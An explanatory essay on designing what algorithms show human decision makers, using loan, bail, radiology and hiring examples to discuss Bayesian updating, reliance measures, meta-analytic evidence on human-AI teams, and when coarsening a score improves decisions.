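# Choosing what an algorithm shows a human decision maker so that its recommendations are followed when right and overridden when wrong

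## Background: algorithmic advice and the person who decides

Algorithms advise on many decisions that people still make themselves. A bank's software estimates whether an applicant will repay, and a loan officer decides whether to lend. Judges consult risk scores when they set bail, and hiring managers use ratings of candidates. The decision maker is the person who sees the algorithm's output and has the final say. Someone else, the designer, chooses beforehand what the decision maker will see, which may be a proposed action, a score, some reasons, or nothing. Economists call this kind of problem information design, since one party controls what another learns before the other acts. The designer wants the decision maker to follow the advice when it is right and override it when it is wrong, but people often reject right advice and follow wrong advice.

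### One loan

For a single application, the officer can lend or refuse, and nobody yet knows whether the applicant would repay. Suppose the bank gains 1,000 dollars on a loan that the applicant repays, loses 4,000 on one that goes bad, and neither gains nor loses by refusing. This example has three of the four parts that *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) uses to define a decision problem: an uncertain state, a set of possible actions, and a payoff for each pairing of the two. The fourth is a signal, meaning any information that bears on the state.

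The cut-off for lending depends on the payoffs. If the chance of repayment is p, lending brings in 1,000p − 4,000(1 − p) dollars on average, which is positive only when p exceeds 80%. Different payoffs would give a different cut-off. Hullman and colleagues use the example of a traveller deciding whether to book a flight that may run late. With the points they assign, the traveller should not book if the chance of a delay is above about 36%.

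The bank's algorithm uses the applicant's file to estimate a 70% chance of repayment. This estimate is its assessment. Because 70% is below the 80% cut-off, the algorithm recommends refusal. A recommendation is the action proposed in one case. The recommended policy is the rule that gives a recommendation for every case, which here is to lend at 80% or above and otherwise refuse.

The officer can take the 70% at face value only if the algorithm is calibrated, which means that its stated probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, 70% of all the applicants who get a 70% must repay. But an algorithm can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for telling one applicant from another, as it would be if it gave every applicant the bank's average repayment rate.

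At the interview, the applicant produced a letter offering a permanent job, which is not in the file. The letter is private information, meaning that the decision maker has it and the algorithm does not.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which the letter should move the officer. In its usual form, the probability of a state θ after a signal v is Pr(v | θ) Pr(θ) / Pr(v). Write this out once for repayment and once for default, divide the first by the second, and the awkward term Pr(v) cancels:

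$$\frac{\Pr(\text{repay}\mid v)}{\Pr(\text{default}\mid v)}=\frac{\Pr(\text{repay})}{\Pr(\text{default})}\times\frac{\Pr(v\mid \text{repay})}{\Pr(v\mid \text{default})}$$

The odds of repayment after the signal equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common the signal is among people who repay as among people who default. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), and odds of o correspond to a probability of o/(1 + o).

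Suppose that at every score, 60% of the applicants who would repay can show such a letter, compared with 20% of those who would default. The likelihood ratio is 3. The algorithm's 70% estimate equals odds of 7 to 3, and multiplying by 3 gives 7 to 1, or 87.5%, which is above the cut-off. Lending now earns 375 dollars on average instead of losing 500, so the officer should override the recommendation.

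The Bayesian benchmark is the decision someone would reach by combining all the available information in this way. An officer under-responds to the algorithm's assessment by giving it less weight than the benchmark does, and over-responds by giving it more.

The same formula applies to the assessment itself. If 90% of all applicants repay, the odds before anyone opens the file are 9 to 1. An assessment of 70% lowers them to 7 to 3, so the file as a whole has a likelihood ratio of about 0.26. The officer could start from 9 to 1 and multiply by the two ratios in either order.

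This multiplication is valid only for information that the algorithm's score doesn't already reflect. If the job letter had been in the loan file, its ratio would be 1 and the answer would still be 70%. An officer who multiplied by 3 anyway would count the letter twice. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, model a hiring manager whose knowledge can overlap with the algorithm's data to any degree. A manager who is impressed by a résumé may be reacting to something that the score already reflects.

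### Why more adherence is not the goal

Adherence is the share of cases in which the decision maker does what the algorithm recommends. Accurate adoption means following the recommendations that are right and overriding those that are wrong. One can rise while the other falls, yet adherence is tempting to maximise because it is easy to measure.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases with two options each, the algorithm is right in 800. One decision maker follows 95% of the advice, whether it is right or wrong. This person follows 760 right recommendations and overrides 10 wrong ones, making 770 correct decisions. A second follows 90% of the right advice and overrides 60% of the wrong advice, making 720 plus 120, or 840, correct decisions. The second person does better than both the first and the algorithm while following only 80% of the recommendations.

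| Decision maker | Right advice followed (of 800) | Wrong advice overridden (of 200) | Adherence | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 800 | 0 | 100% | 800 |
| Follows 95% of all advice, good or bad | 760 | 10 | 95% | 770 |
| Follows 80% of all advice, good or bad | 640 | 40 | 80% | 680 |
| Follows 90% of right advice, overrides 60% of wrong | 720 | 120 | 80% | 840 |
| Follows 81.6% of right advice, overrides 35.1% of wrong | 653 | 70 | 78% | 723 |

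With two options, overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the right decision. The person's number of correct decisions is therefore the algorithm's 800, plus the correct overrides, minus the mistaken ones, and the person beats the algorithm exactly when more than half of the overrides are correct. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, derive the general form of this relationship. At 80% adherence, the person here could make anywhere from 600 to 1,000 correct decisions, depending on which 200 recommendations they override.

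The last row of the table uses the rates of participants in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), who followed 81.6% of the correct recommendations and overrode 35.1% of the incorrect ones. Applied to the 1,000 cases, those rates give almost the same adherence as the successful decision maker's but 117 fewer correct decisions.

Raising adherence helps in one situation, when a person cannot tell right advice from wrong and the algorithm is right more often than not. Out of 1,000 decisions, such a person gets 680 right by following 80% of the advice, 770 by following 95%, and 800 by following all of it. *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* (Schoeffer et al.) makes this point and notes that the person gets no better at judging the advice. A display may therefore raise accuracy only because people use their own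 judgement less, and accuracy alone is not enough to detect this.

Researchers have proposed better measures than raw agreement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies and argues that agreement with an accurate system can look like good reliance when people are merely complying. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) counts only the cases in which the person's own judgement differs from the recommendation, because when the two agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the algorithm. It then distinguishes two kinds of loss. One comes from following recommendations too often or too seldom. The other, called discrimination loss, comes from choosing the wrong recommendations to follow, given how often the person follows them. Most of the 117-case gap above is discrimination loss.

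Guo and colleagues also object to judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be correct. A loan officer who lends to a borrower with an 87.5% chance of repaying has decided well, even if that borrower defaults. It also matters little which source a person follows when both are about equally likely to be right. The labels "right" and "wrong" therefore work over many cases, but the Bayesian benchmark is the fairer standard for a single uncertain case.

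### How people with advice compare with the algorithm alone

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported the performance of people alone, artificial intelligence (AI) alone, and the two together. Differences in average performance are given in standard deviations (Hedges' g). Combinations did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). The difference from the better of the two was −0.27 in decision tasks, where people choose among fixed options, and 0.19 in content-creation tasks, where the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

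The average combines two opposite results. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that kept the interface and the AI's 73% accuracy the same across tasks. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and reached 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to copy it. People alone classified birds with 81% accuracy and reached 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

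Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference across the collection. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, a separate meta-analysis, found only small gains from explanations over AI advice alone. Particular displays could still help or harm, because these comparisons are between experiments that differ in many other ways, and an average over good and bad displays can easily be near zero.

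The shortfall does not seem to be limited to older systems. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they restricted the analysis to studies from 2022 and 2023, but their follow-up found the shortfall again in experiments on generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) built a pipeline of AI agents that finds, reads and pools new experiments, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. By October 2026 it held 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The negative figure rests on only 171 effect sizes, because few of the experiments tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments.

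There is less evidence from medicine. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible studies, but only two measured diagnostic accuracy in a way that allowed pooling. The interval for the pooled effect runs from a large harm to a very large benefit. In studies that also tested the AI alone, the human and AI together did not always do better than the AI.

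The design of the experiments may explain part of this result. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether decisions were correct. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave such feedback in at least one condition. In conditions with feedback, human and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and in conditions without it, slightly worse (g = −0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and no study had varied feedback experimentally, so the evidence that feedback helps is only suggestive. An effect is plausible, though, because people can hardly learn which recommendations to override if they never find out which were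 wrong.

### Why people keep the final say

Given these averages, a bank might wonder why it needs the officer. Vaccaro and colleagues note that legal, ethical or safety reasons can rule out full automation. Someone must also be accountable for the result, and Schoeffer and colleagues describe the human expert as having that role in high-stakes fields.

Private information is the reason for leaving the decision to a person that matters most for design. Retraining the algorithm on the same files would never have brought in the job letter, which turned an expected loss of 500 dollars into an expected gain of 375. An officer who knows nothing beyond the file and reads it no better than the algorithm can add little beyond occasionally catching a malfunction. Discretion can also do harm. In McLaughlin and Spiess's hiring example, the manager who knows more about the applicants may also favour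 those who are pleasant company.

### What the designer can choose

The designer first chooses what kind of information to show. The simplest is a recommendation. The designer could instead show the assessment as a score, the expected outcome of each action, several acceptable options, how uncertain the estimate is, or the reasons behind it.

The algorithm's assessment can also be shown in more or less detail. A disclosure rule fixes in advance what the decision maker will see for each possible assessment. One such rule is to show the percentage. Another is to show *lend* at 80% or above and *refuse* below, which coarsens the score by replacing a detailed number with one of two categories. What each message means depends on the whole rule. For example, a recommendation to hire carries no information if the algorithm recommends hiring everybody, so McLaughlin and Spiess let a person's response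 to a recommendation depend on the rule that produced it.

If the screen shows only "refuse", the officer with the job letter knows that the assessment is below 80%, but not by how much. If applicants assessed below 80% repay half the time on average, the odds of repayment are 1 to 1. The letter raises them to 3 to 1, or 75%, which is not enough to lend. The same officer would lend if the screen showed the 70% assessment. Extra detail can never make decisions worse on average for someone who reasons perfectly and shares the bank's payoffs. The case for coarser displays therefore depends on people who reason imperfectly or have different payoffs from the bank.

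The designer can also choose whether to show a recommendation in a given case. McLaughlin and Spiess include "no recommendation" among the algorithm's possible outputs, and Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, let the machine give advice only at critical moments. Without a recommendation, the person has to make an active decision, which may be better when they have strong private information. The designer can also delay the advice. Some systems ask for the person's own judgement first, but people may then stick with it. Across the ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), the AI was right 77% of the time, yet people tended to keep their initial judgement whether that judgement was right or wrong.

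If software carried out its own recommendations, the best policy would be the one that is right most often, weighted by the payoffs. McLaughlin and Spiess show that this policy is rarely the best one to recommend to a person, because the designer then has to maximise the result of the person's final decisions, including overrides and cases where the algorithm gives no advice.

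## Finding out how recommendations are misused

A designer has to know which mistake people are making before choosing a display to correct it. A loan officer who gives the algorithm too little weight may need a more persuasive display. The same display would harm a colleague who already follows every recommendation without opening the file. Both officers make avoidable mistakes, so the designer can't tell from their accuracy alone which problem the bank has.

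### What participants need to know

An experimenter can call a decision mistaken only if the participant had enough information to make a better one. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, test this by asking whether a perfectly rational person, given exactly what the participants saw and heard, could have worked out the best action. That person would need to know every part of the decision problem, including the payoffs, and enough about how the signals relate to the states to assign each state a probability. A base rate and the algorithm's accuracy can be enough for this, as can a set of past cases with their outcomes or a display that states the probability.

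Suppose an experimenter shows participants loan applicants with a 70% chance of repayment and pays for each correct prediction. Participants should then predict repayment, because it is the more likely outcome. If the experimenter later scores those predictions using the bank's payoffs, which justify lending only when the chance of repayment is above 80%, they will all look like mistakes. If participants aren't told the payoffs, they have to guess them, and differences between their guesses will look like differences in skill.

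Hullman and colleagues applied the test to 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Of these, 39 had a right answer to compare decisions with, and in all 39 the researchers reported flaws in people's decisions, such as relying on the AI too much or too little. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information to support such a claim, and 3 of those 10 did so in only some of their conditions. Another 4 reported too little detail to classify. Some researchers told participants how accurate the algorithm had been on earlier data, then showed them cases on which its accuracy differed. Participants in the remaining studies may well have been biased, but the experiments could not establish it.

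People can lose performance on a well-defined problem in four ways. They may start from the wrong base rate, misread the display, combine the information badly, or choose an action that doesn't fit their beliefs. A yes-or-no decision doesn't reveal which of these happened. Hullman and colleagues therefore see advantages in asking for a probability as well or instead, with a reward rule under which people earn the most by reporting what they really believe.

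### Weighing the algorithm against one's own evidence

To measure how badly people combine information, researchers often use a formula that the economist David Grether proposed in 1980. It is Bayes' rule in odds form with a weight on each piece of evidence:

$$\text{posterior odds}=\text{prior odds}\times(\text{algorithm's likelihood ratio})^{\alpha}\times(\text{own likelihood ratio})^{\beta}$$

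When α and β are both 1, this is the Bayesian benchmark. An α below 1 moves the algorithm's ratio towards 1, the value for uninformative evidence. With α = 0.5, a ratio of 4 counts only as 2. A β above 1 exaggerates the person's own evidence.

Discounting the algorithm and overrating one's own evidence can lead to the same wrong override. Suppose the prior odds are even and the right action is to accept if the final odds are above 1. The algorithm's evidence favours accepting, with a ratio of 4, and the person's own evidence favours rejecting, with a ratio of 1/3. The benchmark odds are 4 × 1/3, or 1.33, so the person should accept. Someone who discounts the algorithm (α = 0.5, β = 1) gets 4^0.5 × 1/3, or 0.67, and rejects. Someone who overrates their own evidence (α = 1, β = 1.5) gets 4 × (1/3)^1.5, or about 0.77, and also rejects.

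Asking for an exact probability in this one case would not show which error the person is making, because odds of 0.67 fit α = 0.5 with β = 1 and α = 1 with β = 1.63 equally well. The experimenter also needs cases in which the person has no evidence of their own. The second ratio is then 1, and β drops out of the formula. A person who discounts the algorithm will state a probability of 67%, and one who overrates their own evidence will state 80%, which is correct. Both would accept the recommendation, so the experimenter could not tell them apart from their decisions alone. The experimenter can isolate β in the same way by hiding the algorithm's output.

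| Stated probability | Both kinds of evidence | Algorithm only | Own evidence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark (α = 1, β = 1) | 57% | 80% | 25% |
| Discounts the algorithm (α = 0.5) | 40% | 67% | 25% |
| Overrates own evidence (β = 1.5) | 43% | 80% | 16% |

The two errors need different remedies. Showing the first person that the algorithm is accurate might help, but the second already interprets the algorithm correctly and probably needs to learn how often their own hunches are wrong. The next section describes a fact-checking experiment in which people made the second error, overconfidence in their own evidence.

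### Radiologists who count the same X-ray twice

People can mistakenly count evidence twice when the algorithm has already used it, like the loan officer who counts a job letter that is already in the file. In medicine, the doctor's evidence often overlaps with the algorithm's because both use the same image. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested how 227 professional radiologists handle this overlap.

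The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They always saw the image. In some conditions they also saw an algorithm's probability for each disease, in others the patient's clinical history, and in others both. The algorithm worked from the image alone, and the radiologists knew this. Before starting, they read about its accuracy and went through fifty example cases with its output. For each patient, they estimated the probability that a disease was present and said whether they would treat or follow up. In two of the three versions of the experiment, the same radiologist judged the same patient with and without the algorithm. One of these versions left at least two weeks between the readings so that memories could fade.

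Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer. By this measure, the algorithm was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of the two would have been more accurate than either. Seeing the algorithm's probabilities reduced the average gap between them and the radiologists' assessments by 18%, but did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history did improve it, reducing the gap between their assessments and the specialists' average opinion by 4%.

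The flat average combines gains and losses. Radiologists did better with the algorithm when it gave a disease a very low probability, and worse when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. Underweighting the algorithm cannot by itself explain the losses, because someone who gives it too little weight still moves in the right direction, though not far enough, so any resulting change in their decision is an improvement.

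Double counting can move a decision maker's estimate away from the algorithm's. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease and the algorithm gives one patient a 30% chance. Taken by itself, that is evidence for the disease, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. But a radiologist who has studied the same image and arrived at 50% may well need to lower that estimate, because the algorithm arrived at a lower one from the same image. A radiologist who treats the two readings as separate evidence will instead multiply even odds by 3.9 and raise the estimate to 79%.

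Agarwal and colleagues compared several models of how radiologists revise their beliefs. In the best-fitting model, radiologists treat the algorithm's reading and their own as independent. They also give the algorithm a weight of only 0.26, against 0.88 for what they believed beforehand, which includes the base rate as well as their own evidence. The two errors can occur together. Even with a weight of 0.26, the radiologist in the example would move from 50% to 59%.

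The data also support a more specific prediction, about the 22.5% of readings in which a radiologist who ignored the overlap would move in the opposite direction from the benchmark. In those readings, seeing the algorithm's output moved the stated probabilities 4.2 percentage points further from the specialists' verdict, whereas an ideal reasoner would have moved 8.5 points closer. Radiologists revised downwards when the algorithm confidently ruled a disease out, which does not fit the possibility the researchers considered that fear of liability makes radiologists revise only upwards.

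The estimated weight of 0.26 depends on how the model treats the overlap. It rises to 0.53 in a rival model in which radiologists allow for the overlap, though that model fits the data much worse. An analyst who gets the overlap wrong will get the weight wrong too. We also can't tell from the weights why radiologists behave this way. They may reason badly, or they may reason well from a mistaken idea of what the algorithm knows, and Agarwal and colleagues don't settle which. Radiologists also varied a good deal, and 48% of them improved with the algorithm's help.

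### Recruiters who may stop looking

Some people follow bad advice because they never examined the case file. In the formula, their own evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1, as if they had none. Their stated probabilities look the same as those of someone who studied the file and disregarded it, so the experimenter has to record how long people spend on the file and what they open.

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* gives a simple model of why a better algorithm could make over-reliance worse. For example, a recruiter might be able to find the right answer with certainty by checking an application thoroughly, but dislike the effort as much as a 10-point drop in the chance of being right. If the algorithm is 92% sure, the recruiter skips the check and is wrong 8% of the time. If a weaker algorithm is only 85% sure about the same applicant, the recruiter checks and is always right.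 Skipping the check is rational for the recruiter because the effort outweighs the 8-point gain in accuracy, but the employer bears the mistakes. Displaying the score more clearly would not change that calculation, but higher pay for accuracy or an easier check might.

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick the candidates with strong mathematical ability. The applications came from real people who had taken an international skills test, so their ability was known. Recruiters were randomly assigned to work with no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or one that was practically perfect. Those with an AI knew its accuracy. Everyone first practised on 12 applications with feedback, and those with an AI used it for the last 8. The remaining 32 applications counted, and recruiters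 could earn a bonus of up to 20 dollars for accuracy.

The evidence is thin for the study's well-known finding that recruiters did better with the weaker AI. Recruiters made the right choice 72.3% of the time without AI, about 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the stronger one. Chance could easily produce the difference between the two AIs (p = 0.52). On a 10-point scale that also accounted for recruiters' confidence, the weaker AI's advantage was statistically borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls).

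The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application, and those with the weaker AI spent about 10 seconds more. Those with the stronger AI took about as long as those with none. The weaker AI seems to have prompted extra care, while the stronger one seems not to have made recruiters any more careless than they were without AI. The groups did not differ clearly in how often recruiters clicked to reveal information.

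Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, adds a more basic objection. Recruiters with the 85% AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had copied it, but they lost about 11 points by overriding it. Given how well they could judge the applications themselves, they relied on it too little, not too much. Collins also points out that one group read that the firm was "very pleased" with the stronger AI's choices, while the other read that it was "pleased" with the weaker one's, so it is impossible to know whether recruiters responded to the accuracy figures or to the wording.

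### Reluctance to contradict a recommendation

A decision maker can also weigh all the evidence correctly and still follow bad advice, because being wrong after an override is worse for them than being wrong in agreement with the machine. The loan officer with the job letter, who puts the chance of repayment at 87.5%, should lend. But suppose a default after an override would bring an inquiry, so the officer treats it as a loss of 8,000 dollars instead of 4,000. The cut-off rises from 80% to about 89%, and the officer refuses. More information about the applicant's file would change the decision only if it raised the officer's estimate above the new cut-off. A later section covers a model with this kind of penalty for departing from advice.

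Courts provide some evidence that recommendations are misused. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a recommendation to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40%. Albright thinks the recommendations changed judges' incentives, because a judge who releases someone on an algorithm's recommendation is less open to blame if the release turns out badly.

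Evidence from elections supports the same conclusion. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and there was little change in how often defendants broke the terms of release. Public scrutiny had changed, but the algorithm had presumably not become more informative for those few weeks.

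In an experiment, a person who states the right probability and then takes the wrong action may be showing this reluctance, but not necessarily. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an online experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested, and found that participants were better at stating probabilities than at making yes-or-no predictions. The participants had no career to protect, so some people evidently struggle to turn a belief into a decision for other reasons. A cleaner test is to show everyone the same score and randomly vary whether an explicit recommendation appears beside it.

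### Judges who override risk scores

Outside the laboratory, nobody asks judges for probabilities, so researchers see only their decisions. A judge might override a recommendation because they know something the algorithm doesn't, because they are mistaken, or because they prefer to release more people than the algorithm's designers do. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes a way to control for that preference.

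The researchers studied bail decisions in a large US city where judges see two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing a court date and one for a new arrest, with a recommendation to release or detain. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 80 defendants out of 100, they compare that judge's choices with releasing the 80 who have the lowest risk scores. A judge who is more lenient than the algorithm's designers but ranks defendants in the same order will match the algorithm exactly, so any difference in misconduct has to come from ranking defendants better or worse than the algorithm does.

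Nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released, so outcomes are missing for the people the algorithm would have freed but judges jailed. But cases reach judges more or less at random, and some judges release nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers could therefore plot misconduct against release rates across judges and extend the pattern to the point where everyone below that score is released. Without this step, the estimated share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on what one assumes about the detained defendants.

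The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random.

The successful judges overrode about as often as the others, and in similar-looking cases. Angelova and colleagues conclude that the two groups differ in how they use private information. The less successful judges gave too much weight to weak predictors, such as an out-of-state address, and too little to aggravating factors noted in the file, which are much more predictive. They became more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, they attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race,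 while the successful judges named mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. The evidence on these mechanisms is only suggestive.

This analysis assumes that judges are trying only to prevent misconduct, as the law in that city requires. The results held up when the researchers counted only certain kinds of misconduct or looked at particular groups of defendants. The method would be harder to defend for sentencing, where judges may legitimately have several aims.

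### Following too often, or following the wrong advice

The good and bad judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates but with opposite results, so telling judges to override less would have affected both groups. Guo and colleagues' distinction between two kinds of loss is useful here because an experimenter can measure each separately. The experimenter must record each person's answer before showing them the algorithm's, to identify the cases where the two disagree.

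Suppose a decision maker and an algorithm disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, so exactly one of them is right each time. In 60 cases that share a recognisable feature, the algorithm is right 80% of the time. In the other 40, it is right 30% of the time. The best policy is to follow it only in the first 60, which gives 76 right answers. Always following it gives 60, and never following it gives 40. Now suppose the decision maker follows it 70 times, in 50 cases of the first kind and 20 of the second.

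| Policy | Times algorithm followed | Expected right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the algorithm | 100 | 60 |
| The actual person | 70 | 62 |
| Best choice of 70 cases to follow | 70 | 72 |
| Best choice at any rate | 60 | 76 |

The person falls 14 short of the best result. The reliance loss is 4 of the 14, and comes from following the algorithm 70 times instead of 60. The remaining 10 are the discrimination loss, which comes from not choosing the best 70 cases in which to follow it. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by 16, the most that anyone could gain over the better single source, to compare experiments with different payoffs.

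Technically, this person over-relies on the algorithm. A designer who noticed only that might add a general warning to trust it less. If the warning led the person to drop 10 of the 70 at random, they would mostly drop cases where the algorithm was probably right. The expected score would fall from 62 to about 59, below the algorithm's score alone.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Gagan Bansal and others, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal's team had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it too often, but nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In a second experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfect reasoner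 combining their judgments with the AI's would have done little better than the AI alone. Even so, people had a smaller discrimination loss when shown the AI's accuracy than when shown highlighted words in the review.

The estimate of the best possible result is a weak point in the calculation. When every case is unique, as with written reviews, an analyst can always find some feature that happens to separate the AI's successes from its failures in the data, which makes the estimate too high. Guo and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which gives a lower, more cautious estimate, and reached the same conclusions. For the law-school questions, they suggest explanations that help people recognise where the AI is likely to fail, rather than ones that adjust people's overall trust in it.

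## Choosing how finely to disclose the algorithm's score

How much detail people see is one of the easiest things to change when they misuse an algorithm's assessment. The bank's screen could show 70%, a coloured band, or only a yes or no. The best level of detail depends on the mistakes people make and on how much information they have that the algorithm lacks.

### Why a perfect reasoner should see the full score

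Showing a more detailed score never makes decisions worse on average if the loan officer reasons perfectly and shares the bank's aims. An officer who sees 70% can work out that a coarser screen would have shown "refuse", and can still do whatever they would have done in response to that. Such an officer acts differently only when doing so raises the expected payoff. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) prove this result in *Calibrated Coarsening* for a bank that chooses the display and a loan officer who makes the decision.

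A biased officer could also ignore the extra detail in a finer score, but doesn't know when to. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) points out that such an officer chooses the action that looks best under a mistaken belief, so more information doesn't guarantee a better result.

Bißbort, Heyen and Shayegh give a medical example in *Inform and persuade* (2026). Some malaria patients can take drugs that clear dormant parasites from the liver, but these drugs are dangerous for people with an inherited enzyme deficiency. The clinician chooses a moderately or highly accurate test for the deficiency, and the patient then decides whether to take the drugs. If the patient is biased, a moderately accurate test can be worse than no test. Full disclosure is still best in this model as long as the bias is moderate, but it means revealing the patient's actual enzyme status, whereas a bank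 that discloses everything it has reveals only a fallible score.

### A worked example of pooling

Suppose accepting a bad loan and refusing a good one are equally costly, so the officer should accept whenever the odds of a good loan are above 1. The algorithm gives each application a low, medium or high score. The designer can show the officer the exact score, or pool medium and high into a single "yes".

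| What the officer sees | Chance if the loan is good | Chance if it is bad | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 |
| High | 0.48 | 0.03 | 16 |
| "Yes" (medium or high) | 0.78 | 0.13 | 6 |

The ratio for "yes" comes from adding the probabilities in each column and then dividing, which gives 0.78/0.13, or 6.

Before seeing the score, one officer puts the odds of a good loan at 1 to 2, a probability of one third. This officer discounts the algorithm, using α = 0.5 in the weighted version of Bayes' rule, and so takes the square root of its likelihood ratio. A high score counts as 4 instead of 16 and raises the odds to 2, so the officer accepts. A medium score counts as 1.73 instead of 3 and raises the odds only to 0.87, so the officer refuses. This refusal is a mistake, because the benchmark odds after a medium score are 1.5. Accepting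 only the high scores gives correct decisions in 80.7% of cases (⅓ × 0.48 + ⅔ × 0.97).

With the pooled display, the officer counts "yes" as √6, or 2.45. The odds rise to 1.22, so the officer accepts both medium and high scores. Correct decisions rise to ⅓ × 0.78 + ⅔ × 0.87, or 84%, which matches the benchmark. Pooling works here because the high score was stronger than needed to persuade this officer and the medium score was slightly too weak.

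This calculation assumes that the officer knows the pooled ratio is 6 and applies the weight to that ratio. In Dreyfuss and Hoong's own illustration, the person instead considers each score that "yes" might stand for, discounts each one separately, and averages the results. The officer would then put the chance of a good loan at 57% instead of 55%, and would accept under either assumption. But an officer who took "yes" to mean no more than a medium score would keep refusing.

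The same display can lead other officers to worse decisions. An unbiased officer whose own evidence gives odds of 1 to 8 should accept only applicants with high scores, and does so when the screen shows the score. A pooled "yes" raises the odds only to 6 to 8, so this officer refuses everyone and misses the good loans among high-scoring applicants. The display can also harm the officer who discounts the algorithm, when their own evidence is a little less favourable. At odds of 1 to 3, a high score would have persuaded them, but "yes" does not.

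| Officer | Odds before the score | Correct with three scores | Correct with "yes" pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts the algorithm (α = 0.5) | 1 to 2 | 80.7% | 84.0% |
| Discounts the algorithm (α = 0.5) | 1 to 3 | 84.8% | 75.0% |
| Unbiased | 1 to 8 | 91.6% | 88.9% |

In *Paternalistic Information Design*, Braghieri (2026) states when coarsening can completely undo a bias. The categories must be safe, meaning the biased person takes the best action for each one, and lossless, meaning they keep all the value the original information would have for a perfect reasoner. "Yes" meets both conditions at odds of 1 to 2. At 1 to 3 it is lossless but not safe, because accepting is the best response and the officer refuses. At 1 to 8 it is not lossless, because medium and high scores call for different actions. Braghieri also shows that biased reasoning is hardest to correct this way in decisions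 where information would be most valuable to a perfect reasoner.

The designer therefore needs to know how the gains and losses balance across all cases. Measuring how accurate people are at each score is a simpler way to find out than modeling their biases and private evidence in detail.

### Predicting the effect of a display from accuracy at each score

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) develops a method for yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a statement is true. The method uses one curve, V(x), the share of correct decisions people make when they see a calibrated probability of x. To estimate it, the designer shows people the full score and records how often they are right at each value. The curve already reflects people's own knowledge, their biases and any effort they save by relying on the algorithm, so the designer doesn't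 have to measure these separately.

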